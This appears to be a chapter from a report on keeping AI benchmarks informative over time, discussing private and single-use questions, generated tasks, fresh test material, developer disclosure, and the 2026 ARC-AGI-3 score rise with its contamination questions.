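A sealed set of questions works well for testing one update, but keeping a test informative for years is harder. Each time a tester runs a company's model, the company may see the questions, and each score helps developers choose what to change next. Test organisers usually combine several partial remedies.

### Private questions

As long as a test's questions stay private, developers can't train on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them, so models can't memorise the answers.

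ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. (They are unrelated to the multiple-choice benchmark called ARC.) Anyone can download the public tasks, but only a few trusted parties see the fully private ones, which the foundation uses for its prize competition. It tests commercial models on a third, "semi-private" set, which requires sending the tasks to each company's servers. The foundation makes the companies agree not to keep the data, and it leaves web search off because a search could leak the tasks. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the test about once a year.

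A leak could damage an adversarial test more than an ordinary one. An engineer who read a log of 50 failed questions about overlapping events would see what they had in common and could write training examples without knowing the official answers. Testers can avoid this risk with open-weight models by running them on their own computers.

Outsiders can't easily check a private test. Reviewers needed to see the questions in Humanity's Last Exam to find that some of its reference answers were wrong. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, and three academics review its methods, though not each result. It takes donations from AI companies but gives donors no special access to hidden tasks. A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file before the test, which is a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the file. When the tester eventually releases the questions,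 anyone can confirm that they are the originals and judge whether they were any good.

Another check is to compare scores on public and hidden tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system whose developer tuned it on 120 public tasks. It scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private set, which the paper presents as a sign of limited overfitting. But with 120 tasks, chance could move the public score by nearly eight points in either direction, so the true gap could be zero or about ten points. ARC Prize accepts outside submissions on this test only if the two scores are within three points, a limit that some systems would fail by chance even without overfitting.

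Commercial rankings are also starting to use private questions. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in October 2026 that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The leading model's advantage over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, and IT之家 concludes that public questions had inflated scores. That may be partly right, but the new version also gives more weight to agent tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those.

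### Single-use questions and limited feedback

Developers can fit a model to hidden questions by testing many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Organisers can prevent this by using each question only once, and can reduce it by limiting how many scores developers see and how precise those scores are.

ARC Prize used both methods in its 2025 competition. Teams saw their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest. After it closed, the organisers reported final results once, using the fully private tasks. A team that had fitted its system to the live leaderboard would have gained little in the final results.

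For commercial models, ARC Prize decides what to test and warns companies that its evaluations are not a development tool. If it tests a model before release, it publishes the score within 30 days of the release, which makes it harder for the company to hide a bad result. As worded, though, the rule doesn't cover versions that the company never releases.

Testers need many questions if they use each one only once. With the assumptions used earlier for a randomised test, a tester needs about 63 sealed questions to detect an excess gain of 20 points. Testing a single skill in a model with five major updates a year, as GPT-4o had, would use up about 315 questions a year. Puzzles like ARC Prize's take far more work to make than short questions, because designers have to invent each one and people have to try it. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described plans for hundreds of interactive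 environments for the next version of the benchmark, and the foundation released 135 in March.

Limiting feedback deprives developers of information they could use for honest repairs. A company that receives only a total score can't tell which skill its model lacks. The limits also don't prevent a developer from writing its own questions of the same type and training on those, which requires no feedback from the organiser.

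### Questions generated by program

A program can turn one template into thousands of questions with new names and numbers, and work out the answers at the same time. Testers can then use each question only once with almost no extra effort, and a model that has memorised old answers will fail. GSM-Symbolic did this with school arithmetic, and McCoy and colleagues did it with sentence pairs.

A test made of generated questions can still be too narrow if the questions all follow the same template. For example, another thousand versions of Nezhurina and colleagues' family puzzle would not have revealed how narrowly their retrained Llama model had learned it.

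Developers can also get around a private test by generating their own tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this could work on the ARC Prize team's first two tests, which use small coloured grids.

1. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats the process.

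If a model has practised on millions of tasks, a hidden task may closely resemble one of them. The team believe that leading models gained an advantage of this kind, deliberately or not. Their published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC tasks represent colours as numbers, and the model used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt gave neither the colours nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show that anyone generated tasks in bulk, or how much the training raised the score.

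To make their third test more varied, the team checked whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the environments were probably too similar. Writers of adversarial questions could use the same check. For instance, the rule "give back the first time mentioned" solves every question about ovens and washing lines, so a thousand such questions test little more than one does. A tester can then keep whole templates private as well as individual questions.

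### Questions from new material

Some organisers publish their questions but replace them faster than developers can train on them. LiveBench takes questions that a program can mark from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their publication dates, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. Anyone can inspect the questions, which removes the main objection to private tests.

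Models score lower on LiveCodeBench problems published after their training cutoffs, which is reasonably good evidence that fresh questions remove the advantage of familiar wording. But new contests still resemble old ones, so a model can do well by learning the usual types of problem. A chatbot with web access may also find a solution soon after the contest ends. And new questions won't necessarily test a known weakness. For example, a new programming contest probably won't show whether a chatbot that used to miscount letters has improved.

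Frequently replacing test questions makes scores from different years hard to compare, since the new questions may be harder. Artificial Analysis responded by publishing a second index alongside the new version of its existing one. The second index places the main language models released since November 2022 on a common scale.

### Ordinary tests beside adversarial ones

An adversarial test covers a model's weak spots, so a model may improve greatly on it while improving little, or even getting worse, on other questions. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, the damage to RoBERTa showed up only on outside datasets, so developers need to test models separately on ordinary questions.

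The best ordinary tests are independent of both the model and the people trying to fool it, like the specialists' test in the twenty-round study. Writing one is slow, but a developer can easily reuse existing tests if they cover many tasks and the model hasn't trained on them.

Ordinary tests can't replace adversarial ones, because rare failures barely affect their scores. If only 1% of ordinary questions require a skill, even a perfect repair raises the score by at most one percentage point, which random variation could easily hide. Developers who report both scores show readers how well the repair worked and how much it matters in general use.

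### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, combines several of these remedies. A model plays simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out each game's rules and goal for itself. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, and it never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

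The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a human baseline:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / model's actions)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for that level. The foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, completing only the first one as efficiently as the baseline earns one-fifteenth of the total, or 6.7%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that a model completed hardly any levels.

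The table shows how scores on the semi-private set rose. All of these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that presents each game to a model and carries out its moves. In this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March release) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
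| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

The second and third scores come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto, the fourth from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The starting score depends on the human baseline, though it is close to zero either way. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The 0.50% figure comes from the paper's April revision, which uses a middling player instead.

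Astra also scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Many people compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including the news site TNW, which admits this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The comparison mixes two kinds of test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for Sol from similar settings. With them, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI described a tripling, so Sol's 7.8% and 38.3% may come from different sets of games.

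Changing how a model retains its earlier reasoning can therefore greatly raise its score without retraining. Some of the rise on the standard harness may also come from newer models writing better notes rather than working out the rules better.

The environments are hidden, so models can't have reached these scores by copying solutions to the public games. They could have memorised the semi-private games only if those games had leaked. ARC Prize can't rule out a leak because it has sent the games to several companies, although its agreements forbid the companies to keep them. Running Astra on the fully private games would be a good check, but it would expose those games too.

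Even when the test environments are hidden, a company could train a model on thousands of similar games generated from the public examples, and ARC Prize can't inspect its training data. The foundation tries to keep systems prepared specially for the test off its official leaderboard, but it can't always recognise them. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but this doesn't show whether it had practised on similar games. Those people were playing for the first time, so a practised player would also be expected to beat them.

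Comparing public and hidden scores doesn't help much here either. The foundation's paper describes the hidden games as harder than the public ones, while its current testing policy describes the semi-private games as easier. Without knowing how the sets differ in difficulty, nobody can tell how large a gap to expect from a system that wasn't tuned to the public games.

An independent test provides better evidence. Claude Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that in one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games.

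Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the second result could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader, though much smaller, gains on Witness. The tests use different scales, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare, but practice on ARC-AGI-3's format alone would not easily explain improvement on both. These results concern Opus 5, so they don't show how much of Astra's further gain would carry over.

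### Disclosing which failures entered training

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by describing their training. According to The Decoder, Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain. But the developer of the ARC-AGI-2 system disclosed using the 1,000 training tasks and the 120 public evaluation tasks to design it, and choosing its final settings based on the public evaluation tasks, so readers know to discount its public score.

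A useful disclosure would state whether the developer trained on the reported questions themselves, reworded copies or similar generated questions, and whether it also changed the system prompt or tools. For example, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", it could have added how many letter-counting examples it had used in training and how the old and new versions did on 500 other words. Such a statement would take little work and wouldn't reveal the training data.

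Disclosure prevents readers from mistaking a regression test for a capability test, but it depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge. Developers may not know everything in their training data. Researchers found copies of a benchmark's test questions in Olmo 3's training set only because its developers had published the data. Companies may also hesitate to tell competitors which weaknesses they worked on. They could give the details to an independent evaluator instead, although the public would then have to trust the evaluator.

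### Publishing some failures and withholding others

People who find a failure have good reasons to publish it. Users learn what not to rely on the model for, other researchers can check whether the question is fair, and every developer can look for the same weakness. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a tester who keeps the examples secret to protect a benchmark puts the benchmark ahead of patients' safety.

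If testers publish every example, nobody can tell afterwards how far the fix extends beyond them. Developers may believe they have fixed a model's medical advice when they have fixed only its answers to the published questions, leaving patients at risk. Publishing a safety failure can also teach people how to cause it.

Testers can split each family of questions at random, as in the randomised test described earlier. They give one half to the developer as real examples to work with, privately if the questions are dangerous, and keep the other half sealed to test how far the repair extends. Testers should also publish a description of the weakness, because a developer who understands it can write varied examples instead of relying on the tester's.

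Withholding half of a small family of questions, or its most unusual templates, may leave the developer with a narrower fix, because fixes in several of the earlier experiments were broader when the training examples were more varied. For an urgent failure with only a few known examples, the tester should hand over all of them and write new questions for the retest. In other cases the delay can be short, because the tester can release the sealed half as soon as they have tested the updated model, in time for the next update. GPT-4o's updates were about ten weeks apart on average. The tester then needs a new sealed group for the next round.
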